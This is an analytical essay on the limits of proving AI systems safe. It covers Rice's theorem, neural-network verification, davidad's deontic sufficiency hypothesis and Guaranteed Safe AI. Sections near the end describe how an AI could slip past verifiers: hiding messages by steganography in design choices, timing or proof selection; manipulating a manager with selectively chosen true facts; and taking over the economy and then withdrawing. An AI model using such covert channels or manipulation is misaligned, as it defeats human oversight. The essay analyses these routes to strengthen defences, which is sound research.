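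Rice's theorem rules out any single procedure that correctly classifies every program as safe or unsafe. It still allows a procedure that is never wrong but sometimes answers "don't know". It also allows people to prove that a particular program is safe. For any single program, either the procedure that always prints "safe" or the one that always prints "unsafe" is correct. Finding out which is hard, but a proof can do it.

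### The claim that nobody can contain a superintelligence

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies Rice's argument to AI. It defines a superintelligent machine as one that takes the state of the world as input, acts on the world according to its output, and can simulate any other program. The machine counts as containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm humans, and lets it act otherwise. The paper constructs the two-step program above, replacing the instruction that opens the valve with one that harms humans, and concludes that no strategy can contain such a machine.

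The mathematics is correct, but the conclusion depends heavily on the definition of "containable". Under that definition, a strategy fails if it ever blocks a harmless action, even if it blocks every harmful one. For example, a gatekeeper that keeps a drone safe would still fail if it once sent the drone home early to avoid a gust that never came.

Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that approximate solutions are possible, but say that people would then have to accept a small, positive error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful. A sound verifier also makes errors, but because it rejects any machine it is unsure about, its only errors are rejections of safe machines.

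They also expect little from formal verification, because it works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, whereas a superintelligent machine would use a general-purpose programming language and respond to the whole state of the world. The seL4 microkernel is a counterexample to the point about languages. It is written mostly in C, a general-purpose language, and the proof that it keeps programs apart holds whatever programs run on it. The point about the state of the world is stronger, but it is an objection to the world model, which would have to cover an enormous range of situations, and has little to do with Turing's theorem.

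The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge replied a month later with *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which points out that people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. CSER adds that designers could build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary programs. This second point has become weaker since 2021, because AI agents now routinely write and run new code. For these agents, a proof has to be about the environment where the code runs, as it is with seL4.

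Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers. A Turing machine is the simplest standard model of a computer, and a busy beaver is one that writes the most symbols before stopping of any machine with the same number of internal states. No procedure can identify the busy beavers of every size. Their 2016 preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, noted that about 40 five-state machines seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the question for every five-state machine with a proof checked in Coq. It also found a six-state machine whose behavior depends on an unsolved problem similar to the Collatz conjecture. People can therefore prove things about particular programs where no general procedure exists, though even a tiny program can be too hard for them.

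### Guarantees by construction

Melo and colleagues use Rice's theorem to show that no verifier can decide, for every AI model, whether all its outputs pass the judge. But designers can build an unlimited number of systems that are provably aligned, in the judge's sense, by starting with components that provably pass and combining them only in ways that preserve that property.

They recommend above all that AI systems always stop after a limited number of steps, and claim that this would make other properties decidable, including alignment. The length of the input needs a limit too. Consider a program that receives a number *n*, runs another program *T* for *n* steps, and then stops. It causes harm only if *T* finished within those steps. This program stops on every input, but to decide whether any input makes it cause harm, we would have to decide whether *T* ever stops. With fixed limits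 on both the number of steps and the length of the input, a verifier can try every input.

A language model that produces one piece of text from a prompt of limited length meets both conditions. An AI agent might not, because it runs the model in a loop until the model signals that the task is finished. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing library, says in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a trivial loop is the only difference between a tool and an agent. Melo and colleagues suggest adding a counter that ends the run after a fixed number of steps. The judge would then have to assess whole runs, since a series of acceptable steps can add up to an unacceptable result.

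### The claim that AI can't be safe, trusted and general

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no system can have three properties at once. They define the properties as follows:

- A system is "safe" if it never makes a false claim. For every instance of a task, it either answers correctly or abstains.
- A system is "trusted" if people assume that it is safe.
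- A system is an "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, if it has a non-zero chance of solving every instance for which a human has a provably correct solution.

Suppose the task is to determine whether programs always stop, and let *A* be a safe system that always finishes and gives the same output for the same input. Let *G* be a program that runs *A* to check whether *G* itself always stops. *G* runs forever if *A* outputs "always stops", and stops at once otherwise. *A* can't output "always stops", because that would be false and a safe system makes no false claims. So *G* stops. Anyone who accepts that *A* is safe can prove this, but *A* can never output it, so *A* is not an AGI.

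Retraining *A* to handle *G* doesn't help, because somebody can write a new program that calls the retrained system. A time limit doesn't help either. For any limit, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that provably doesn't stop within it, but *A* can't give that answer without running for almost that long. They also relax the definition of safety to cover systems that answer at random, as long as the probability of each answer is within 0.25 of the true probability. Any such system that always finishes must abstain on some program that provably stops with probability at least 0.99.

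These proofs show much less than the words "safe" and "AGI" suggest. A system that gives correct instructions for making a nerve agent is safe by this definition, and so is one that abstains from every question. A system fails the definition of AGI if it misses a single instance, even if that instance is a program written to contradict it. People fail a similar test. Suppose a program asks Alice whether it will stop, then runs forever if she says yes and stops otherwise. If Alice never says anything false, she can't say yes, but Bob can. Panigrahy and Sharan say that they aren't arguing that human reasoning is superior, and that a safe and trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting instances.

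A reliable safety verifier must leave some questions unanswered, as Rice's theorem already implied. That limit gives no reason to think that a particular network is impossible to verify.

### The claim that every safe system has a proof

Omohundro has claimed almost the opposite. In online discussions of his work with Tegmark, he argued that if a safety property holds for a system, then by Gödel's completeness theorem a formal proof of it exists.

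Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that, in first-order logic, any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. This is his completeness theorem. A model here is any structure in which all the axioms are true, not a "world model". Omohundro's argument also depends on the false premise that whatever is true of the actual system is true in every model of the axioms.

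Suppose a program searches through all possible proofs from the standard axioms of set theory and opens a valve if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If the axioms are consistent, as mathematicians believe, no such proof exists, so the valve stays shut and the program is safe. But proving from those axioms that the program is safe would also prove that the axioms are consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

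This doesn't contradict the completeness theorem, which guarantees a proof only for statements that are true in every model of the axioms. Some models contain extra "numbers" beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on, one of which encodes something that counts as a proof of 0 = 1 in that model. The statement "the valve stays shut" is false in those models, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a proof of it.

The proof would be easy if we added the consistency of set theory as a new axiom. But it would then rest on one more assumption, and someone could write another program that looks for contradictions in the enlarged set of axioms.

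Nobody would use this program to control a real valve, and Omohundro has a better case for ordinary software. If a program's inputs and running time have fixed limits, every true statement about whether it opens the valve has a proof, because somebody could in principle write out every possible run. This argument doesn't need the completeness theorem, but neither it nor the argument from that theorem shows that the proof will be short. Omohundro accepts that proofs about complex systems can be very large and recommends designing systems to keep them manageable.

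For a physical system, the axioms also have to describe the surroundings. A safe system can fail verification if the axioms leave out the fact that makes it safe, as happened with the delivery robot that failed only because its world model was so cautious.

In another comment, Omohundro limited the claim to systems that "actually guarantee" a safety property. If he means that safety follows logically from a description of the system, he is right that a proof exists, but the claim then doesn't cover systems that merely happen to be safe.

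### Why a finite network is still too hard

A network with a fixed number of weights, a fixed-size input and a fixed number of steps is finite, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it. Melo and colleagues point out that a verifier can run the network on all 2*ᴸ* inputs of *L* bits and give each output to the judge. The question is therefore decidable in principle.

In practice there are far too many inputs to check. A black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 bits, so there are about 10²³⁶ possible pictures. A computer that had checked a billion billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10³⁶. If a chatbot accepts prompts that are 1,000 word fragments long, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 fragments, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts.

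Verification tools therefore use the structure of the network. Many networks consist mainly of additions, multiplications by fixed weights, and rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with 0. Once we know which ReLUs receive positive numbers, the rest is linear arithmetic, and standard methods can quickly find the network's largest possible output. But *n* ReLUs can have up to 2*ⁿ* combinations of positive and negative inputs.

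In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A method that could verify every such network quickly could therefore be used to solve thousands of other problems quickly, including many that computer scientists have worked on for decades.

To see why, take a logic puzzle made up of conditions such as "at least one of *a*, *b* and *c* is true", and write 1 for true and 0 for false. The expression 1 − max(0, 1 − *a* − *b* − *c*) equals 0 if all three are false and 1 otherwise, so a single ReLU can test the condition. For a condition that mentions "not *a*", we replace *a* with 1 − *a*. A network can test 50 such conditions and add up the results. Proving that its output never reaches 50 is then the same as proving that the puzzle has no solution, and nobody knows a fast method that works for all such puzzles. (The full proof also deals with inputs between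 0 and 1.)

NP-completeness is about the worst case, and trained networks may be easier to verify than networks built to encode puzzles. A verifier can also save time by accepting a looser bound. Suppose a network has one input *x*, between −1 and 1, and adds the outputs of two ReLUs, max(0, *x*) and max(0, −*x*). The sum is the absolute value of *x*, so it never exceeds 1. A quick method bounds each ReLU separately. Each outputs at most 1, so this method gives an upper bound of 2, which is correct but looser than necessary. A slower method handles positive and negative *x* separately. In each case one of the ReLUs outputs 0, so the upper bound is 1.

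Suppose the network has 100 inputs like this and adds up the outputs of all 200 ReLUs. The quick method gives a limit of 200, but the true maximum is 100. The slower method gives the right answer, but if it goes through every combination of signs, it must check 2¹⁰⁰ cases, or about 10³⁰.

### What verifiers have managed so far

Katz and colleagues tested their method on 45 networks from a prototype system for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Each network had only 300 ReLUs. They proved, for example, that if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn.

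Verification tools have improved a lot since then. The annual competition for these tools has included an image classifier with 138 million weights. But the tools only had to prove that the classifier gives one particular picture the same label when the pixels change very slightly. Such a proof doesn't apply to any other picture, and people have to supply the correct label. The judge's theorem would have to cover every input, including prompts that no person has considered.

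Frontier models are also much larger. Kimi K2, an openly available language model released in 2025, has about a trillion weights, roughly 7,000 times as many as the image classifier. Hatfield-Dodds thinks that even a model with a few billion weights is far too large for these tools to verify usefully.

He also warns against treating the numbers inside a computer as exact. In the common 32-bit format, for example, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 afterwards gives 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A proof that uses ordinary arithmetic would treat the two calculations as identical. A verifier can allow for rounding, but it must then either follow the order in which the hardware adds the numbers or cover every possible order.

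### Compact proofs

Understanding how a network works can shorten a proof. In the example with 200 ReLUs, the ReLUs come in pairs, and each pair computes an absolute value. Someone who notices this can prove that each pair contributes at most 1, so the whole output is at most 100. The proof takes 100 short steps instead of 10³⁰ cases, and the limit is exact.

In 2024 Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tried this approach on 151 small transformers, the type of network that most language models use. They had trained the transformers to pick the largest of a few numbers. Four numbers from 0 to 63 give about 16.8 million possible inputs, so running a network on all of them proves exactly how accurate it is. The researchers compared this exhaustive check with shorter proofs that relied to varying degrees on understanding how the network works. They devised 102 proof strategies in total.

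Shorter proofs generally guaranteed a lower accuracy, even though the networks were the same. The guarantees were better when the researchers' account of the mechanism more closely matched what the network did. A compact proof is also a test of how well someone understands a network, because a wrong or incomplete account leads to a weak guarantee.

The main difficulty was that trained weights follow a neat mechanism only approximately. Suppose each of the 100 pairs in the example is off by up to 0.05 in either direction. A proof has to allow for the case where all the errors are in the same direction, which raises the limit from 100 to 105. In a network with many layers, each layer can magnify the error allowance from earlier layers, until the guarantee is too weak to be useful.

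Later that year, some of the same researchers studied a network that does clock arithmetic (on a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2). They found that its ReLUs together approximate the area under a curve, much as a row of thin rectangles does. This let them bound the error of the whole layer without examining every input.

People already understood both tasks completely before anyone trained a network to do them. Nobody has a comparable account of how a language model writes a business plan or decides whether to follow an instruction. More capable AI may work out such accounts much faster than people can, and may also write the proofs. But it can't find a short proof if none exists, and nobody knows whether one exists for any property as broad as alignment in a network with a trillion weights.

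Tegmark and Omohundro suggest using AI to extract the algorithm that a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code with a proof. People would then run that code instead of the network. This helps only if the algorithm is simple enough to extract. Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that explicit software will outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so he expects networks to keep doing some of those tasks.

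### Heuristic explanations

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded, looks for estimates where proofs are infeasible. In 2022 Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu tried to formalise mathematicians' common habit of treating quantities as unrelated until they find a reason not to.

In the example with 100 pairs, a proof has to allow for a total error of 5. But if the errors are independent and spread evenly between −0.05 and 0.05, most of them cancel out, and the total is typically around 0.3. This estimate would need revising if 20 of the pairs were later found to err in the same direction more often than not. A heuristic explanation is an argument of this kind about a network. It can be much shorter than a proof, but new information can overturn it.

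ARC hopes to use such explanations to estimate the risk of failures too rare to appear in tests. If a network does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1 per cent chance of triggering the failure. Understanding how the network produces its outputs might reveal the danger even if no test triggers it.

Progress has been slow. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of ARC compared several ways of estimating the chance that a small language model produces a very rare output. Methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activity did better than random testing but worse than importance sampling, which uses inputs chosen to make the rare output more likely and then corrects for that choice. In late 2025 ARC was still working towards estimates based on a network's weights that would be as accurate as random testing for the same amount of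 computing. In early 2026 it published a set of networks with fewer than 1,500 weights each and challenged others to explain them.

Against a deliberate attack, even a good estimate of this kind would give less protection than a proof. A one-in-a-billion failure is rare only if inputs arrive at random, and an attacker who finds an input that causes the failure can use it every time.

### Why a gatekeeper avoids the problem

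Melo and colleagues also describe a gatekeeper in which the judge examines each of the network's outputs and replaces any it rejects with a default output it accepts. The proof that this system always passes the judge is two lines long. It doesn't involve the weights, so it is just as short for a network with a trillion weights as for one with 300 ReLUs.

This works when a judge can decide quickly from only the information available at the time, as with the hospital pump's dose limit. A judge of whether a treatment plan was good for a patient would have to predict the plan's effects. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty in practice.

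A gatekeeper also leaves the network's aims unchanged. Suppose one network chooses doses to improve the patient's health, and another chooses them to do as much harm as the dose limit allows. Both can run behind the same gatekeeper, with the same proof. A proof of alignment would have to hold for the first network and fail for the second, so it would have to depend on how they differ. For existing networks, that requires a proof about the weights, and nobody can yet produce one for a system large enough for alignment to be a concern.

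## Whether catastrophe can be ruled out without specifying human values

A gatekeeper needs a rule for what to block. For a hospital pump, one number is enough. For a system that could endanger everyone, the rule would have to cover every route to catastrophe, and it would save little effort if people first had to write down everything they value. The deontic sufficiency hypothesis is the conjecture that they don't have to. ("Deontic" means concerned with duties and prohibitions.)

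### The hypothesis and the argument for it

David Dalrymple stated the hypothesis in December 2022, writing as davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. The post outlines a plan in which separate AI services model the world, search for strategies within the model and carry them out, while people review each stage. The hypothesis is that a set of features exists that meets four conditions:

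- People can understand the features.
- Each feature gives a score, never higher than 0, to any course of events of limited length in the world model.
- If every score stays near 0, people can be reasonably confident that humanity will very probably avoid an existential catastrophe.
- Technology within the reach of science can, with high probability, keep every score at 0.

Kolly and Segerie, in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), report an analogy that Dalrymple uses. Someone who knows nothing about music can still be confident that a concert won't damage their hearing if the sound stays below 80 decibels. Loudness could be scored 0 if the peak is at most 80 decibels, and otherwise minus the excess, so a peak of 95 decibels would score −15.

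A proof could show that the scores stay near 0 in the world model, but inferring survival from those scores requires the third condition, which depends on human judgement.

The argument from the hypothesis to proofs of control has three premises:

1. To survive, people only need certain outcomes never to happen.
2. People can describe those outcomes much more simply than they can describe a good future.
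3. A verifier can show that a system's actions will not bring about any outcome that fits the description.

If all three are true, a proof of control could be enough for survival without a proof of alignment. Dalrymple is looking for a property that demands more than "don't kill everyone" but much less than all the principles people would endorse after full reflection. He compares this approach to law, where societies have reduced harm by drawing increasingly formal lines around things that are definitely bad. He thinks getting through the present period of danger "does not require loading very much of human values".

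### Whether survival needs only prohibitions

A machine could obey the rule "nobody dies" by locking everyone in a safe room. Dalrymple's property therefore includes a minimum of good things, such as enough resources for everyone to keep at least their previous standard of living. Dalrymple's *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023) adds a few limited tasks, such as supplying clean water. Engineers can measure litres of clean water, but measuring a standard of living requires deciding whether a higher income makes up for losing a home.

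Harm by omission is also hard to prohibit. A participant in *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis*, an online discussion, imagines an AI system that takes over the whole economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stops maintaining the machines, so that everyone dies without the system ever touching them.

The time limit in the hypothesis makes this worse. If the features cover ten years and the machines stop the day after, every score can be 0. Dalrymple suggested that the people in charge might let the top-level strategy run for decades. Kolly and Segerie report that he is optimistic about finding rules that keep people safe for a few weeks, but they warn that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky.

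A natural fix is to require each period to end in a recoverable state, as the simplex design does for vehicles. For the drone, that meant having enough charge to get home. For a civilisation, it would mean that enough people can still grow food, treat the sick and repair power stations without the system. That's harder to define, but it doesn't require a theory of the good life. Another participant suggests counting the shutdown as a broken promise, and so a kind of theft. This works only if the system made a promise and somebody can define a promise formally.

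### Whether catastrophe is simple to describe

Dalrymple concedes in his 2023 list that the absence of a catastrophe is "still hard to specify". He thinks most of the difficulty is in connecting concepts such as "person" to the physical processes that an AI system can affect. If he is right, much of the remaining work is scientific, and AI can speed it up.

His main candidate for a simple rule is that an AI system must respect boundaries, especially those around people. In a comment in *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality*, he calls defending them "nowhere near as ambitious or idiosyncratic as 'human values'". The mathematical tool for describing a boundary is the Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates the inside of something from the outside. For example, if we know everything that reaches a person's skin, lungs and senses, we learn nothing more about what is happening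 inside the person from further facts about the weather.

Such a rule covers violence and pandemics, because bullets and viruses come from outside the body. It doesn't cover cancer, which grows inside, and Dalrymple accepts that a system under this rule probably couldn't cure it. The rule is simpler than human values partly because it conflicts with them, since people would accept a ban on curing cancer only if safety required it.

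In the dialogue *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), Dalrymple says that a strict protector of boundaries would also stop a surgeon from removing a tumour. To permit the operation, the rule would need a formal account of consent, and he does not yet see how to fill in the mathematics. A commenter asks how much carbon dioxide or alcohol someone may put into another person's body before it counts as a violation, given that everybody breathes out. Dalrymple agrees that boundaries are not enough on their own and that clean air and water would need separate rules.

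These borderline cases weaken the hypothesis less than they seem to. A plague that kills a billion people violates any plausible version of the rule, no matter where the limit for alcohol is set. The rule must forbid every catastrophe, but it can misclassify surgery and still keep humanity alive. However, each such mistake rules out a useful application, and the rule still has to work when harm is indirect.

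### Permitted messages and somebody else's server

Suppose a program orders supplies for a warehouse by sending requests to databases that other companies run. A proof shows that it sends only permitted requests, in the right format, at most 100 times a second. One of the databases runs an old version of MySQL with an undiscovered fault that makes it erase its records when it receives four particular requests in a particular order. Each of the four is permitted, so the proof is still correct if the program sends them in that order and the records are erased.

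Critics of the more ambitious plans for safety proofs have used a case like this to distinguish proving that a program withstands attack from proving that it can't damage anything else. Engineers need to understand the program for the first proof, and everything else it can reach for the second. With 50 permitted requests there are about 10¹⁷ possible sequences of ten, and no list of forbidden sequences could cover faults that nobody knows about.

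A sound overapproximation could assume that any request to an unverified server might make it do anything. The gatekeeper would then have to block all such requests, so the program could no longer order supplies from most companies.

Disagreement about values matters very little in this case, since everybody agrees that the records should survive. The problem is the third premise, because the world model leaves out the faulty server. The best remedy is for the database's owner to prove that no sequence of requests can erase records without authorisation, whatever the sender intends. Ammann (*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*) hopes that AI will rewrite software on a large scale with proofs like this, which could end the contest between people who fix bugs and people who exploit them. Until then, old servers remain exposed. Even a verified database will obey an authorised order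 to erase medical records, so somebody still has to decide who may give that order.

### The dispute over DNA synthesis

Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that a DNA synthesiser should not run without a proof of safety. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, takes this to mean that the machine must prove each sequence safe for humans, which he says would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He says researchers can't yet account for about 40 per cent of the RNA in people, and the proof would require quantum chemistry. Andrew Dickson argues that predicting how dangerous a virus is would require simulating a whole human body at the molecular level. He concludes that if nobody can guarantee the safety of a DNA synthesiser, people should expect even less from proofs against loss of control over AI.

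Ammann replies that the proof needs to cover only one step of an infection, the virus's entry into a human cell. Engineers would model whether each viral protein can interact with each protein on the surface of human cells in a way that lets the virus in. The model covers only a patch of cell membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres. If the virus has 10 proteins and human cells display 3,000 kinds, engineers would have to check 30,000 pairs. If no pair allows entry, the virus can't infect anyone, so nobody has to predict symptoms.

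This check is a good answer to the claim that a proof needs a simulated body, but it would miss several kinds of danger. Influenza viruses attach to a sugar on the cell surface, so a model that includes only proteins could overlook them. Herpes simplex needs several of its own proteins to work together, which checking one pair at a time may not detect. Some bacterial toxins damage cells from the outside. A virus that destroys wheat never enters a human cell, but it could cause a famine. Biologists could extend the model to sugars and groups of proteins, but covering the wheat virus requires a broader specification that lists the things people depend on.

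The check would also forbid useful products. Ammann concedes that it would rule out some gene therapies, which often use modified viruses to carry genes into cells. Some vaccines work the same way, and many drugs bind to proteins on the cell surface. She therefore suggests permitting a risky sequence if scientists already have an antibody that neutralises the protein it encodes. Hospitals would be able to make the antibody, and a network would monitor the environment for the protein. She admits that this is beyond current capabilities.

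Her amendment changes the claim from "this sequence cannot infect anyone" to "people could respond in time if it did". Someone would then have to decide how many infections are acceptable before the antibody is available.

In a comment under Ammann's post, Omohundro says that he and Tegmark meant a biosafety board, not the machine, to judge which sequences are safe. The board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show that the synthesiser makes nothing else. Hatfield-Dodds's objection doesn't apply to this version, because comparing a sequence with a list requires no knowledge of biology. The proof is a proof of control, like the one for the pump, though it still needs hardware that nobody can bypass.

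The board would then have to do the difficult scientific work. There are more than 10¹⁸⁰ possible sequences of 300 DNA letters, so it could approve only a tiny fraction, and researchers often want sequences that nobody has made before. A customer might also join two permitted fragments into a forbidden sequence, just as the warehouse program combined four permitted requests, so the board would have to consider what people could build from the approved pieces.

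### Correct advice that manipulates

A hospital manager asks an AI system whether to give it control of drug orders. Ten facts bear on the question, five for and five against, and the answer has room for only five, so there are 252 possible selections. A gatekeeper that checks each statement for truth would pass all of them, but the manager may agree after reading one selection and refuse after reading another.

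To forbid manipulation, the specification has to distinguish changing someone's mind for good reasons from changing it for bad ones. The boundary rule doesn't help, because good advice and manipulation both reach a person through the eyes and ears. Requiring equal space for both sides doesn't solve the problem either, since it misleads the reader whenever the evidence strongly favors one side.

A commenter on Dalrymple's 2023 list challenges the second premise by imagining AI-driven persuasion that leaves everyone effectively insane. The commenter argues that nobody can specify this catastrophe without first specifying human values or working out what counts as good philosophical reasoning.

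Dalrymple's answer is to let the most capable systems submit only a plan and a proof that it meets the specification. People would settle the specification beforehand, with help from AI assistants no smarter than they are. A plan would also lose points for moving the world away from the course it would have taken without powerful AI. The world model would represent human decisions as highly unpredictable, so plans that steer people would gain little advantage in the search. Dalrymple admits that someone could misuse the design by adding a detailed model of how people react to language.

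The commenter replied that any useful action changes the future in countless small ways, and that it was unclear how the scoring would allow those changes while excluding propaganda. Dalrymple's list doesn't define the distance between two courses of events, so the objection stands. Elsewhere he has said it seems plausible that very capable general-purpose chatbots can't be safe until researchers have solved the harder problem of aligning AI with human values. This is a large concession because it excludes open-ended conversation from the hypothesis.

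Even a technical plan can be used for steganography, which means hiding a message inside something that looks innocent. Suppose a bridge has 200 bolts, each of which can safely go in either of two positions. The system can choose among 2²⁰⁰ safe designs, enough to encode a 25-character text. An accomplice who knows the code could read the text from the drawings, and a proof that the bridge will stand wouldn't reveal it.

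### Demanding a unique answer

Ammann's defence against hidden messages requires the system to prove both that its answer is correct and that no other answer is. If *S* is the specification and *a* is the proposed answer, the system has to prove *S*(*a*) and that, for every *b*, if *S*(*b*) then *b* = *a*. The system can then only give the one correct answer or decline, and a choice between two options conveys at most one bit of information.

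The full specification for sorting has this property, so a hostile sorting program has no room for a message.

The protection has limits:

- **Repeated use.** A system that answers or declines 1,000 questions can send up to 1,000 bits, or 125 characters. One commenter suggests limiting how many times people use the system, on the assumption that a short enough message can't harm them. Nobody knows what length is safe.
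- **Timing.** If a system can answer at any of 1,024 distinguishable moments, it can send another 10 bits. A gatekeeper could prevent this by releasing every answer at a fixed time.
- **The proof itself.** One theorem can have many valid proofs, so a system could hide a message in its choice of proof. Only the checker should read it.
- **Harmful truths.** "What number opens this safe?" has one correct answer, and a thief can use it.

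Many tasks have no unique answer without a rule for choosing. For the bridge, a rule that every bolt goes in its left-hand position would leave one design. For a delivery route, the rule could be to take the shortest, with ties broken alphabetically. Adding such a rule can make the proof much harder. Adding up the distances is enough to show that a route is under 500 kilometres, but the system has to rule out every alternative to prove that no route is shorter. With 20 stops, there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible round trips. Good methods avoid checking them one by one, but can still take a very long time on difficult cases.

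Arithmetic, yes-or-no questions in mathematics and optimisation within a fixed model can have unique answers. A business plan, a novel drug or a piece of software usually doesn't, because many different versions would be acceptable. A commenter under Ammann's post asked what fraction of economically valuable work has unique answers, and nobody in the discussion offered an estimate. Advice would have a unique answer only if the best advice were specified, which again requires defining what is good for the reader.

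Ammann therefore offers a weaker version, which limits the entropy of the system's choice, or how much information it can carry. If eight answers are acceptable, choosing one conveys at most 3 bits, or about 3.2 if the system can also decline. This makes more tasks possible, but someone has to prove that there are at most eight acceptable answers, or let a trusted program fix most of the details. Dalrymple similarly proposes limiting the complexity of plans so that they cannot contain a long message. Neither limit detects manipulation, and a manager's decision can depend on a single bit.

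### What each added use costs

A computer with no outputs satisfies almost any prohibition but is useless. Dalrymple has said that the most likely failure of his approach is paralysis, in which the AI system does nothing because no useful plan passes the verifier. That would at least be safe, unless people responded by weakening the specification or turning off the verifier.

He suggests robots that install solar panels as an ambitious task that people could probably specify without paralysis. The robots must not damage animals or irreversibly affect existing structures, and they may talk to people only through a highly structured script. Engineers could define "damage animals" as touching any animal longer than 5 centimetres with more than 10 newtons of force. A proof could use that rule, but the rule doesn't cover insects and would let a robot block the entrance to a nest. Choosing it is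 a value judgement, though a small one that a planning authority could reasonably make.

A safety specification requires more value judgements as the system's reach grows. A controller for an electrical grid can have a precise limit on frequency, but in an emergency it may have to cut off one district to save the rest, and somebody has to decide whether the district with the hospital counts for more. A commenter under Kolly and Segerie's post doubts that Dalrymple's approach could produce a provably safe robot factory, which the commenter considers close to the minimum for useful AI. A proof of the factory's safety might also have to cover what people later do with the robots it makes.

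One way to limit the problem is to compare the system with doing nothing. ARIA's 2026 programme thesis mentions specifications that set an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to that baseline. If a forest has a 0.2 per cent chance of burning this year anyway, robots working there might be allowed to raise it to 0.21 per cent. This avoids blaming the robots for fires that would have happened without them, but somebody still has to define "harmful" and decide how much extra risk to allow. The thesis acknowledges that specifications reflect choices about acceptable risk and competing preferences, and raises the question of how the people affected could have a legitimate say in them.

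### What Ammann claims for Guaranteed Safe AI

Ammann presents Guaranteed Safe AI as a solution to some risks, not all. Besides grids and supply chains, she thinks it suits verified hardware, managing research and development, replacing faulty software, protecting water supplies and transport, and combining DNA screening with antibody production.

She excludes chatbots, chaotic systems, and any attempt to shape an AI system's goals. She also limits the approach to AI that could greatly help someone cause large-scale harm but can't yet discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. A more capable system might find ways to cause harm that no human world model includes.

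Another exclusion covers problems that depend on what particular people do, unless their behaviour averages out. Suppose each of a million homes independently has a 10 per cent chance of running a kettle at a given moment. The total will nearly always be within 1,000 of 100,000, so a grid controller can plan for it without predicting what any one home will do. Averaging doesn't help when the homes are not independent, for instance when many people make tea at half-time in a football match, or when a system advises only one manager.

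Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, then cite the dangers of general AI to argue that it is important. Ammann's best reply is that the narrow applications protect what a dangerous AI system would attack. For example, a verified water plant is harder to sabotage, whoever built the attacking system. She adds that many narrow applications could together provide broad protection. They could, but separate proofs don't together prove that nothing catastrophic will happen, because harm can arise from interactions that none of the models includes.

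### Where control is enough

For a pump, an operating-system kernel or a synthesiser with a list of permitted sequences, people can separate control from alignment almost completely. They make the value judgement once and write it down as a number or a list. The proof then holds whatever the AI system's goals are. People must make more of these judgements for grid controllers and solar-panel robots, but they can still do so without agreeing on a theory of what is good.

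Ruling out catastrophe cannot be separated from specifying human values when a system advises, persuades or acts freely on the internet. Such a system does most of its good and harm through people's decisions or through machines nobody has modelled. A limit on its outputs therefore guarantees little about the consequences, and a useful limit on the consequences has to distinguish good influence from bad.

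The deontic sufficiency hypothesis is therefore plausible for catastrophes that happen by physical means, such as an engineered plague, provided the world model includes the way the catastrophe would happen. Nobody has offered a comparable rule against a catastrophe in which AI persuades people to give up control. Dalrymple proposes stopping very capable systems from talking freely to people, but companies already sell that kind of conversation to the public.

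## The argument that powerful AI must come with a proof

Some proofs of control already work, and others may one day help against dangers such as engineered plagues. Tegmark and Omohundro make a much stronger claim, that no other approach is likely to save humanity from powerful AI. Their case has four premises:

1. A system smarter than the people who built its safeguards will find any flaw they left open. If the system or its user is malicious, it will exploit the flaw.
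2. Only a proof can show that no flaw is left.
3. People can produce such proofs in time, with AI doing most of the work.
4. The properties that people can prove cover the harms that matter most.

Proponents conclude that nobody should run powerful AI without a proof that it is safe. The premises about flaws might be enough to justify a ban on unproved systems. But the ban would rule out powerful AI altogether if proofs came too late, and it would protect nobody if the proofs covered the wrong harms.

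Tegmark and Omohundro accept that their plan would be expensive. They compare the cost with the 2023 world economy of $105 trillion and ask whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion. They also argue that anyone who prefers another approach should explain in detail how it guarantees success.

### Tegmark's proposal for a law

In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposed a milder rule that would make AGI illegal unless it came with provable, or at least quantitative, safety bounds. He compared this to the law on medicines, which forbids companies from selling a drug without figures for how many people will suffer side effects. The secure hardware that Tegmark and Omohundro propose would enforce the rule automatically.

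The comparison with medicines supports only the milder rule, because drug companies assess side effects by giving the drug to a sample of patients and counting the cases, not by proving theorems. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular reaction, the company can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000, because at that rate the chance of seeing no cases would be 0.999 to the power 3,000, or about 5 per cent.

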